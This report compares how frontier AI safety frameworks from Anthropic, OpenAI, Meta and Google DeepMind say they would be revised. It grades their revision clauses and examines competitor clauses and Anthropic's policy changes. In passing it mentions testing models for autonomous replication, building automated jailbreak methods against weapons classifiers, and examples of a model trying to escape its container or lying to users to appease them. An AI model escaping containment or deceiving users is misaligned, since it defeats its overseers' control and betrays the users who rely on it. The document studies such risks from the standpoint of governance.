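# Do Frontier AI Safety Frameworks State What Evidence Would Revise Them?

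## Frontier safety frameworks and two kinds of evidence

A frontier safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI developer will manage the risk of catastrophe from its most capable models. The developer describes abilities that would make a model dangerous, promises to test for them, and lists the protections it will have in place if a model has them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

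Developers write safety frameworks largely about models that nobody has built yet, so some of what they write will be mistaken. They may set a danger level too high, or rely on a test that measures the wrong thing. METR found that all twelve companies had made some provision for updating their frameworks. Such a provision can be minimal, and a developer can include one without stating in advance which observations would show that it had got something wrong.

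### A threshold and its safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a level of capability, called a threshold, at which an AI system can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. Anthropic attaches safeguards, or measures that lower the risk, to this threshold. Classifiers, which are AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers, must be at least as robust as the company's first generation. Trusted users can get exemptions, under access controls. Testers keep trying to break the protections, some of them for bounties. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who had them could run the model without the classifiers.

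Other developers set different thresholds for the same danger. OpenAI's threshold, as METR quotes it, depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect, at a severe scale, when the model helps people with low to medium resources. A developer writing a threshold therefore has to choose whose abilities count, what to compare the model's help with and how much harm is too much, and it could be wrong about any of these.

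Anthropic (2023) published the first frontier safety framework on 19 September 2023, and credited the underlying approach to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, METR's name at the time. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gave a general definition of such a policy, in which a developer specifies what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go on until the protections improve. If a model can do a certain thing, then certain safeguards must be in place before training or release continues. Anthropic modelled its scheme loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens, and committed itself to pausing whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to protect them. It noted that the analogy breaks down at the higher AI levels, which describe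 systems nobody has built, whereas even the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist today. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each signatory agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below them.

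### Applying a rule and doubting it

An action trigger is evidence that a model has reached a threshold, so the framework's existing rules apply. For example, if a model reaches the threshold on the developer's weapons test, the developer applies the required safeguards. Revising evidence is evidence that the framework itself is wrong. If volunteers using that model then do no better in a laboratory than volunteers using a search engine, the developer has a reason to change the test.

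A framework can contain many precise action triggers without stating what evidence would justify revising it. A numerical threshold usually doesn't provide a way to prove the policy wrong, though it can look as if it does. For example, a pass mark of 50 per cent determines when the developer must act, but it gives no way to tell whether 50 was the right number.

A single test result can also provide both kinds of evidence, and Anthropic planned for this in its 2023 policy by designing its tests to trigger before a model became dangerous. It aimed for a sixfold gap in "effective compute" (roughly the computing power a model would have needed without any improvement in training methods) between the first model to trigger a test and a dangerous one, and it planned to test again at every fourfold increase. A model that narrowly avoided triggering a test in one round could therefore grow only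 fourfold before the next, which would still leave it short of the sixfold danger point.

One of these tests concerned autonomous replication, a model's ability to keep itself running and gather resources without human help. The trigger was a success rate of 50 per cent over a list of tasks. If a model reached that rate before the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic had undertaken to pause training and find out whether the model was close to being dangerous. If it was, the rules would have worked as intended, and training would stay paused until the company had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place. If the analysis showed instead that the model was nowhere near the danger point and the test was "overly conservative", Anthropic would write new tests, amend the policy and resume training.

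The score is 55 on either reading, so the company needs other evidence to choose between them. It also has a financial interest in the choice, because under one reading the training run stops, and under the other it continues with a rewritten test. Even a developer acting in good faith can much more easily conclude that a test was overly conservative if it decides what counts as overly conservative after seeing the score, rather than writing down the criterion beforehand.

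The opposite error is also possible. Anthropic foresaw that a model might, after its release, be found to pass a test it had earlier failed, because the testers had not drawn out its full ability. The company would then stop deploying the model to new customers and assess the risk to existing ones. If the assessment revealed an emergency, the company would also hold a post-mortem and change the policy. The same discovery would therefore trigger the policy's rules and be evidence against them.

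Evidence for revising a framework can emerge even when no model has reached a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force for automating AI research. It wrote in the same notice that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder, and that the assessments it needed were more subjective than it would like. No safeguard came into force as a result, but the company had learned something about its testing method.

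### What a developer can revise

Developers can revise five parts of a framework. For each part, the record contains either past revisions or differences between developers that show why a revision would matter.

- Threshold level. Under its 2023 policy Anthropic would have strengthened its safeguards for any model that passed the replication tasks. In October 2024 Anthropic turned that level into a checkpoint that only prompts further testing and faster preparation, having concluded that such abilities did not call for the stronger safeguards.
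- Threat model, the account of who would do the harm and by what route. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as METR quotes it, tied the higher of two weapons thresholds to moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic now ties it to a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.
- Test method. Reviewing its first year, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as having it reason step by step. A model can look weaker than it is under such a test, even if the threshold behind the test is perfectly placed.
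- Safeguard. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to hold against sophisticated insiders. The weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought they would more likely get one by tricking the deployed model than by stealing the weights.
- Scope, meaning the dangers and models that the framework covers at all. In the versions that METR compared, Google DeepMind included harmful manipulation among its dangers, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

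Threshold and test are the two concepts people most often confuse. The threshold is the level of danger the developer cares about, and the test is a proxy for that level. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a guide to good practice for AI companies, expected a gap between the two and advised developers to keep narrowing it. A surprising test score may therefore be evidence that the proxy is poor, not a reason to revise the threshold.

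### A scale for revision clauses

A revision clause is the passage where a developer says who may change its framework, when and why. The revision grade, from 0 to 4, measures how precisely the developer has named the evidence that would lead it to revise the framework. The clauses in the table are invented, and all concern the same danger to make them easy to compare.

| Grade | What the developer has written down | Invented clause |
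|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about revision | "We test every new model for its ability to help novices make biological weapons." |
| 1 | That the text may change | "We may update this framework as our understanding of the risks improves." |
| 2 | A date for review | "We will review this framework at least once a year." |
| 3 | A kind of event that prompts review | "We will review our biological threshold after any serious misuse of a model." |
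| 4 | A checkable observation, what it would change, and in which direction | "If novices using a model that failed our written test complete the laboratory tasks twice as often as novices using a search engine, we will lower the test's pass mark, so that weaker models trigger safeguards." |

For grade 4, we take the standard for "checkable" from the UK government, which wanted developers to tie their risk thresholds to "specific, testable observations", so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met a threshold. The government applied this standard to triggers for action, and we apply it to evidence that would revise a framework. The officials also doubted that anyone could write testable observations for every risk while the science of evaluation was so young, and they left room for expert forecasts and unexpected findings. Their doubt applies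 here too, since no developer can list all the ways in which it might be wrong. But a framework needs only one clause that meets the standard to reach grade 4, because it takes the grade of its most precise clause.

An action trigger gets no credit on this scale, however exact it is. Anthropic, for example, defines a doubling in the pace of AI progress and gives the example of a ninefold yearly gain becoming an 81-fold one. This definition helps the company decide whether a model has reached the threshold, but it would take a different observation to show that doubling was the wrong threshold.

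A high grade also doesn't prove that a framework is good, because the grade measures only how much an outsider can know in advance about what would lead a developer to revise its framework. A developer could earn one by naming an observation that will never occur, and a company that promises only an annual review could use it to make thorough changes.

This scale is this reference's own, not one that developers or regulators use, and applying it takes judgement. For example, Anthropic's 2023 rule about overly conservative tests is hard to grade. Anthropic named an observation (a test that goes off when the model is more than a sixfold step from danger), the thing to change (the test) and, by implication, the direction (less cautious). On paper that is grade 4. But a year later Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not give confident predictions about the size of that buffer, and that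 its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish it. If nobody could measure the sixfold gap, the observation could not be checked, and a strict reader would give the rule a 3.

### Labels for past changes

A revision clause shows what a developer expected would lead it to revise its framework, and the changes it later made show what actually did. We label each change by its reason and its direction.

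Three of the reasons for a change are findings about models (what they can do), tests (how well they measure it) or threats (who would cause harm, and how). The other labels are feasibility or cost, competitors, law, and wording. A change made because a safeguard proved too expensive, or because rival companies had not adopted it, may well rest on evidence. These changes have their own labels because evidence that a developer misjudged what it could practically do may not tell us anything about how dangerous the models are. The labels record the reason the developer gave, which may not be its actual reason.

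A change's direction is stricter if the developer must now do more or act sooner, looser if it must do less or may act later, and neutral if its obligations stay about the same. Anthropic's removal of insiders from the scope of its security standard, which was based on a finding about threats, is therefore a looser change.

Many cases are harder to classify. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between its regular rounds of testing from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. That reason could reasonably be classed as a finding about the tests or as a concern about their burden. The direction of the change is easier to classify, because the label depends on what the developer is required to do, not on the benefit it hoped for. The new interval allowed Anthropic to test less often,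 so the change counts as looser, even if the tests got better.

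## What the current frameworks say about revising themselves

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names, in its current framework, a checkable observation that would lead it to raise or lower a threshold. Both companies say that their frameworks will change and who will approve the changes. They are most specific about evidence when it concerns another developer's conduct, such as the release of a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

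### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic calls the policy a "living document" and promises to "continually update" it. The company expects to learn more about capabilities and risks, refine its safety measures, and gain experience in a field where the danger depends on many developers. The passage scores 1 because it doesn't specify what Anthropic would have to learn before changing the policy.

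Anthropic is more exact about procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and log how it differs from the old one. The company usually explains its changes in that log, but the policy only requires it to record them.

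Anthropic has not set a date for reviewing the policy's content. It regularly reviews whether it is implementing the policy, and about once a year it commissions an outside party to check whether it followed the main procedures. That check covers compliance, "not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass it even if a threshold were set at the wrong level. In March 2025 the company promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. That promise would have scored a 3, but it is no longer in the policy as of version 3.4.

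Risk Reports could supply some of the missing evidence. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, discussing whether its models have crossed a threshold and how well its safeguards work. It also reconsiders whether some of its past decisions to use new models internally still seem reasonable given what it has since learned. When outside reviewers examine a report, they say where they disagree with its main claims, so a reviewer could publicly conclude that a threshold was too high. Anthropic doesn't say how it would respond, and the policy doesn't require it to change the threshold or explain why it hasn't.

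Anthropic's stated reason for being so general is that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or on which safeguards will then be enough. It would be even harder to describe what evidence would show that a threshold is in the wrong place. This is a fair point about the harder thresholds, such as the one for automated research, but it is less persuasive for the weapons thresholds, where Anthropic has already written down some checkable results in a separate document, its Frontier Safety Roadmap.

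The Roadmap is a public list of goals for improving security, safeguards and other protections. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company failed to reach it. The purpose is to keep pressure on the company's own teams, who would feel none if they could lower a goal whenever they fell behind. This is the only passage on revision in the policy that rules out a reason for changing something.

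The rule covers the Roadmap's goals but not the policy's thresholds, and "strive to avoid" is weaker than a prohibition. Anthropic also allows changes that reflect its "evolving understanding" of how to reduce risk, so a team that missed a goal could probably describe its change of plan in those terms. The main protection against this is publicity, since Anthropic keeps past Roadmaps online and must discuss in each Risk Report any goals it changed or missed.

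Anthropic's goals can be quite specific. In February 2026, the company set out to build its own method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's protections. The method had to match or beat the combined findings of the hundreds of participants in Anthropic's bug bounty when tested on the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September.

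An outsider with access to the results could check that claim. But the goal Anthropic set in February doesn't say what the company would change based on the comparison. If an automated system finds many jailbreaks that hundreds of paid people missed, the bounty was a weaker test of the classifiers than Anthropic had assumed. Anthropic could have said in February how large a gap would lead it to require stronger classifiers. That commitment would have scored a 4, and the company already planned to collect the data.

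The Roadmap may also be where some larger revisions begin. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a 19 October edition in which Anthropic suggested that policies for stopping the deployment of dangerous models may also need to cover the pace of AI development. The company plans to set out a policy framework on pace by mid-January 2027. Its concern is about scope, because a developer could follow every rule about individual models while the field as a whole moved too fast for anyone's safeguards.

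### OpenAI

OpenAI has two frameworks in force. The main one is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version dates from 15 April 2025. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. When it published the newer framework on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

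The Preparedness Framework is also a "living document". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and can do so without the group. The board may reverse the decision. OpenAI promises to review the framework "for continued sufficiency" at least once a year, and that promise by itself would earn a 2.

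Other passages raise the grade to 3. The clearest one is about safeguards. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI thus identifies a recognisable kind of event that would lead to a review, but it doesn't say how many failures would count or what it would change afterwards.

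OpenAI is most informative about scope. It tracks a capability closely, with thresholds and required safeguards, if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible. Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Measurable. Testers can build or adopt evaluations that closely follow the potential for that harm.
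- Severe. At least one plausible scenario reaches that level of harm.
- Net new. Nobody could do the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021 or so.
- Instantaneous or irremediable. People feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to undo it.

An outsider can use this list to work out what kind of finding would change the framework. For example, OpenAI placed autonomous replication in a lower tier, called Research Categories, because its account of the threat was not yet mature. It listed moving replication to the tracked tier as a possible response. If researchers produced a convincing account of how replication leads to severe harm, and a test that measured it well, OpenAI would have grounds to make that move and set thresholds. Conversely, if someone showed that people could already cause the same harm with 2021 tools, OpenAI would have grounds to stop tracking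 the capability.

This comes close to a 4 because it states what would change and in which direction. It falls short because two experts with the same information could disagree over whether a causal path was "plausible."

OpenAI has most of what a grade 4 clause on test methods would need, but it doesn't state one. It runs automated evaluations with "indicative thresholds", which are scores set in advance as a sign that a model may have become dangerous. It then validates the results with what it calls deep dives, which can include laboratory studies. Suppose a model scores well below the indicative threshold on biology, and a laboratory study then finds that the model helps novices a great deal. OpenAI could conclude from the study that the model had crossed the real threshold, but it doesn't say that it would also lower the indicative threshold for the next model. It says only that it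 watches for better ways of drawing out a model's abilities and reassesses its evaluations "as needed".

In an appendix, OpenAI names observations that would count against a safety claim. One possible claim is that a model reliably understands and follows instructions. As evidence against it, OpenAI lists the model "trying to escape a container" (the restricted computing environment it runs in) or lying to users to appease them. Anyone with the logs could check whether either had happened. OpenAI offers these as illustrations and doesn't commit to them. They also concern one model, so a failure would undermine the case for releasing that model but wouldn't change the framework. Still, developers could write similar "examples against" claims about thresholds.

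The Frontier Governance Framework describes its revision procedure more fully but is less specific about what evidence would prompt a revision. Seven offices or groups can propose a change, including the Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel and the chief information security officer. OpenAI's legal department runs the process. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee material changes, and OpenAI publishes the changes and its justifications within 30 days. The requirement to justify changes goes further than Anthropic's record-keeping requirement.

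OpenAI assesses this second framework at least every 12 months. It may consider factors such as changes in the law, model capabilities and safeguards, incidents elsewhere in the industry, and new best practices. A score of 2 is more accurate than a 3 because the assessment is prompted by the calendar and incidents are only one factor OpenAI may consider, though a generous reader could give a 3 for mentioning them.

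The same document contains the best statement either company has published of what evidence would prompt a revision, though it applies to decisions about models and not to the framework's thresholds. Before OpenAI accepts the risk of releasing a model, it documents why the risk is acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A revision clause should state such conditions for the thresholds, but OpenAI has published none. The public may not see the conditions for models either, because OpenAI commits to writing them down and chooses which details of its assessments to publish.

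### Meta and Google DeepMind

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, formerly called the Frontier AI Framework, is in its second version. Meta says it will review the framework "at least annually" and update it as appropriate, including to reflect developments in the technology and in its understanding of risks and benefits. The Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for updates, under the supervision of the Chief AI Officer. The annual review gives Meta at least a 2.

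Meta also has a procedure for finding gaps in its own list of dangers. It organises its framework around catastrophic outcomes, and for each outcome it describes threat scenarios, the ways someone might bring it about. It periodically holds workshops with experts to look for outcomes or scenarios it has missed, and designs new tests for any they find. This is a real mechanism for correcting omissions by adding tests. Its weakness as a public commitment is that the only evidence specified is the experts' own conclusion, and Meta doesn't say what they would need to see before calling a scenario new and serious.

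Meta has no fixed set of evaluations either. It calls the evaluation of AI models a "nascent science" and chooses tests according to each model's abilities and the latest research. Meta can therefore replace a bad test easily, without amending a rule, but outsiders will find the mistake harder to see because Meta never has to announce that the old test was wrong.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework scores at least 1, because METR found that all twelve companies provide for updates. Google DeepMind's published statement about other developers could affect the whole framework, and is discussed below with the competitor clauses.

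### Updating a report and updating a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all name evidence more precisely when the document they would revise is a report on a particular model.

Anthropic publishes an extra risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. OpenAI updates its report on a model covered by the EU's AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined", for example by a serious incident or by further training that changes what the model can do. Every six months, it also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. Meta promptly updates a report when circumstances materially alter its earlier assessment, for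 instance after a major incident involving the model, or when it releases the weights of a previously closed model.

All of these would earn a 3 if they applied to frameworks. The difference matters because the same event can undermine both a model report and the framework. For example, a developer might test a model, find it below the weapons threshold and release it with light safeguards, and someone might then use it to make a pathogen. Under any of the three policies, the developer would have strong grounds to reassess that model. But the incident may also mean that the threshold was too high, in which case every other model that passed under it needs reassessing too. The passages on model reports don't direct the developer to reconsider the threshold. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the lawyers might take the incident into account at the next annual assessment, which could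 be most of a year away.

This is because a report on a model describes that model at one time, so it is fairly easy to say what would make the report out of date. A threshold is a judgement about how much danger society should accept and where that danger begins, and a single event rarely settles it. Even so, a developer could commit to reviewing a threshold within a fixed number of days after any serious incident involving a model it had rated below that threshold. Such a commitment would score only a 3, but it would close most of the gap.

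### The grades

| Framework | Date | Who approves changes | Scheduled review of the text | Most precise evidence named | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Learning more about capabilities, risks and safeguards | 1 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | 15 April 2025 | Chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse | At least yearly | Evidence that safeguards are not working; five criteria for scope | 3 |
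| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Legal department runs the process; two boards have oversight | At least yearly | A list of factors, including incidents in the industry | 2 |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Undated | Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible, under the Chief AI Officer | At least yearly | New threat scenarios from expert workshops | At least 2 |
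| Google DeepMind, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic | As METR found them in December 2025 | Varies | Varies | Some provision for updates | At least 1 |

Each of the twelve developers gets at least a 1 for its better document. OpenAI gets a 3, Meta at least a 2 and Anthropic a 1. METR's finding establishes only that the other nine score at least 1, so some of them may well score higher than Anthropic.

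The grades for Anthropic and OpenAI are fairly stable. Even if the five criteria were judged too vague to count, OpenAI would still earn a 3 for its passage on failing safeguards. The only grounds for raising Anthropic's grade are its promises about competitors, which don't count here because the grades above cover only evidence about risk.

### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause usually rests on the idea of marginal risk, the danger that one developer's model adds to the danger that already exists. Suppose a rival releases an unfiltered model that anyone can download and that can guide novices through making a pathogen. A terrorist whom OpenAI's filters block can now use the rival's model instead. OpenAI's filters still cost money and annoy legitimate biologists, but they prevent less harm than before.

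OpenAI's clause applies when a rival develops or releases a system at one of OpenAI's two danger levels, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability. To do so, it must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's shorter announcement of the same changes, repeats these conditions except the promise to share information.

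In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (*Fortune*, 2025), Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model it rated a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could lead to that outcome, but it only allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards as far as the conditions permit, and a Critical model would still need some. OpenAI has not said what happens if the rival later improves, and the clause contains no condition for restoring safeguards to their earlier level.

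In an appendix to version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic describes situations in which it will hold itself to a higher standard because of where its competitors are. Most depend on a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research.

| When Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | What it commits itself to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
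| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| A close competitor cannot make such arguments, or Anthropic cannot tell | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic wrote the first two rows, and the third follows from them. A single careless competitor close behind Anthropic is enough to produce it, because Anthropic would no longer be clearly in the lead and not every competitor would have strong safety measures. Both commitments to delay would then lapse, in what is probably the most dangerous situation for the world.

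If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with other developers, while the risk from the industry as a whole is high, it must explain the comparison in its Risk Report, along with what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. None of these commitments sets a level of risk above which Anthropic must stop.

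Anthropic also makes a promise that applies regardless of where it stands relative to competitors. If it has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, and it could adopt one as good at similar cost or effort, it will make a significant effort to catch up, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. This is the only competitor clause from either company under which a rival's practices count as evidence about safety, since the rival's success is evidence that Anthropic's own safeguard was weaker than it needed to be.

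Google DeepMind makes the broadest and least precise reservation. It says that whether it adopts the protocols in its framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It doesn't specify how many would have to do so or how similar their protocols would have to be. Meta considers competitors' models for a different purpose. It compares each new model with similar ones, including other companies', to anticipate what the new model will be able to do and which risks to test for.

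### Precision about rivals and precision about risk

The scale for revision clauses also works for competitor clauses, so the two can be roughly compared. Anthropic scores 1 for evidence about risk. It scores 3 for evidence about competitors because it describes several situations and says what it will do in each. It doesn't score 4 because the descriptions depend on phrases such as "clear evidence" and "strong arguments", and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

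OpenAI gets a 3 for evidence about risk, and its competitor clause comes close to a 4. The clause specifies what would prompt a change (a rival has released a model at a given danger level without comparable safeguards), what would change (the safeguards OpenAI requires in that area) and, by clear implication, the direction (looser). Outsiders can test what a publicly released model can do and how easily its filters fail, but they could not check an unreleased model in the same way, and "comparable" needs some interpretation. Still, the clause is more specific than anything OpenAI has written about its own thresholds. The closest is its promise to update the tracked categories when it learns "significant new information".

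Anthropic and OpenAI are both more precise about what conduct by rivals would lead them to revise their frameworks than about what evidence about risk would. The difference is large for Anthropic and modest for OpenAI.

Part of this difference arises because a product release is a public event with a date, while a badly placed threshold may never become apparent. That doesn't explain all of it, because a laboratory study that contradicts an automated test is also a discrete event, as is serious misuse of a model that had passed testing. Developers already plan for both kinds of event, but they have not said how either would affect the threshold.

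OpenAI's most precise clause would loosen its safeguards, while Anthropic's scenarios would all tighten its practices. But Anthropic would be starting from a weaker commitment, because in February 2026 it dropped its promise to keep its own models' risk acceptable regardless of what other developers did.

### The case for competitor clauses and against them

Anthropic justifies its approach as a response to a collective-action problem, in which no party can achieve alone what all of them could achieve together. The total danger from AI depends on every developer. If a careful company stops to build better protections while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The careful company also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and with it some of its influence. The world could end up less safe than if the company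 had kept going. On this view, a responsible developer shouldn't promise unconditionally to stop, because keeping that promise would do harm in some circumstances.

The case for dropping the unconditional promise needs two assumptions to hold, both of which could turn out to be false. The first is that rivals would carry on if one company stopped. The second is that the careful company, by staying at the frontier, prevents more harm than its own models and its contribution to the race create. Anthropic says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it was relying on a forecast when it wrote the policy. It has not said what would show the forecast to be wrong. One obvious test would be how other leading developers behave in the months after one of them pauses. If they slowed down too, Anthropic would have a reason to restore some of what it gave up.

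The main objection to such clauses is that they let developers lower their standards together. Suppose that, on an invented scale of protection, two developers stand at 10 and a third releases a model at 4. Under a clause like OpenAI's, each of the first two could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the third. If a newcomer then released a model at 2, the first two could drop to 3, again without breaking a promise. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, and it might. But the company would judge each step against a level of risk that the latest careless release had already raised, so each step could look small even if the total was large.

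The clauses also make it easier to loosen safeguards than to restore them. OpenAI's clause gives it no grounds to loosen anything while every developer has strong safeguards. Once one developer loosens its safeguards, the others may follow, and only Anthropic's promises to match safer competitors would lead any developer to tighten them again. One of those promises applies only if all the relevant competitors are already safe, and the other requires Anthropic to make an effort but not to delay.

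Both companies recognise the danger of a "race to the bottom". OpenAI says it would keep its safeguards above the rival's level to avoid one, and Anthropic hopes its commitments will help to prevent one if developers invest in showing each other that they are safe. But each company judges for itself whether its conditions are met. OpenAI decides whether a rival's conduct allows it to adjust its requirements, and whether the adjustment adds meaningful risk. Anthropic's duty to delay while in the lead ends when it no longer believes it is in the lead. Each company would gain commercially by concluding that a competitor was close and careless. Anthropic would prefer third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough, which would mean that Anthropic no longer made this judgement itself.

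*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is mixed. GovAI's researchers worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change "as an excuse to weaken their commitments" without adding enough in return. On balance, though, they preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. They also valued the new Roadmaps and Risk Reports, but noted that these still depend largely on what the company says about itself.

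Honesty is a strong argument against the old promise if Anthropic really would have broken it under pressure, but it doesn't establish how much weaker the replacement should be. A company can be honest about its constraints and still name a level of risk at which it would stop regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic has not named one.

The objection about falling standards therefore applies most strongly to Google DeepMind's reservation, which could cover the protocols as a whole and sets no limit on how far they might weaken. OpenAI's clause is the best protected on paper, because it requires the company to admit the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's requires the most explanation and approval, but it sets no minimum standard for the most dangerous case.

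### Internal criteria and actual conduct

A developer may have better criteria than the ones it publishes. OpenAI's list of conditions under which it would stop trusting its case for a model could be detailed and strict. Anthropic asks its own staff to look for weaknesses in each Risk Report's methods and gaps in its analysis, and passes their comments to the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees see the unredacted final report. Some of these people may have agreed on what would persuade them to move a threshold. If so, Anthropic's grade of 1 doesn't fairly describe how the company thinks, but it is still accurate about what outsiders can hold the company to.

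The grades also don't predict how often a developer revises its framework. Of the three companies in the table with a published clause, Anthropic has the lowest grade, and it put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. OpenAI has the highest grade and was still using its April 2025 text in September 2026.

In September 2026, OpenAI appears to have designated a model as Critical before updating its Preparedness Framework, although it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 7 August 2026, it determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework"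 and would develop the framework accordingly. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as Critical and linked to the company's announcement of the 2025 version as the framework it was applying.

OpenAI had stated only an expectation, not a promise, and it had already responded to the new evidence in other ways. It had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and imposed stricter security on all work involving Astra. It strengthened its safeguards first and left revising the framework until later. Someone who had read only the framework would have expected the reverse order, and might have missed that the company was acting on the evidence at all.

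On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's policy leaves it free to do this but doesn't say what evidence would lead to such a pause or what would end it, so a reader of the policy could not have predicted the announcement. The pause has limited bearing on Anthropic's collective-action argument. Anthropic argued that a developer which stops alone gives up its place at the frontier, but a company can keep developing models while it holds back releases.

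## How Anthropic's policy was revised, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since publishing it in September 2023. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists what changed each time and usually gives the reason, but it never refers to a criterion that Anthropic had set in advance. The closest thing to one is a rule in version 1.0 about overly conservative tests, but the evidence named in that rule differs from the evidence Anthropic later cited.

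Until 2026 the policy grouped its required safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered models below the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and ASL-3 was stricter and aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. The table lists the main changes except those to the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic added in version 2.0 and has reworded several times since. "None" in the fourth column means Anthropic gave no reason, or gave one that fits none of the labels.

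| Version | Change | Stated reason | Label | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Replication threshold becomes a checkpoint | Abilities at that level would not call for ASL-3 | Threats | Looser |
| 2.0 | A case that the model is far from each threshold replaces fixed tests | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best ones change often | Tests | Neutral |
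| 2.0 | Regular testing every six months instead of three | Frequent testing crowded out thorough testing | Tests or cost | Looser |
| 2.0 | No sixfold buffer or fixed testing effort | Methods go out of date, and nobody can predict the right buffer | Tests | Looser |
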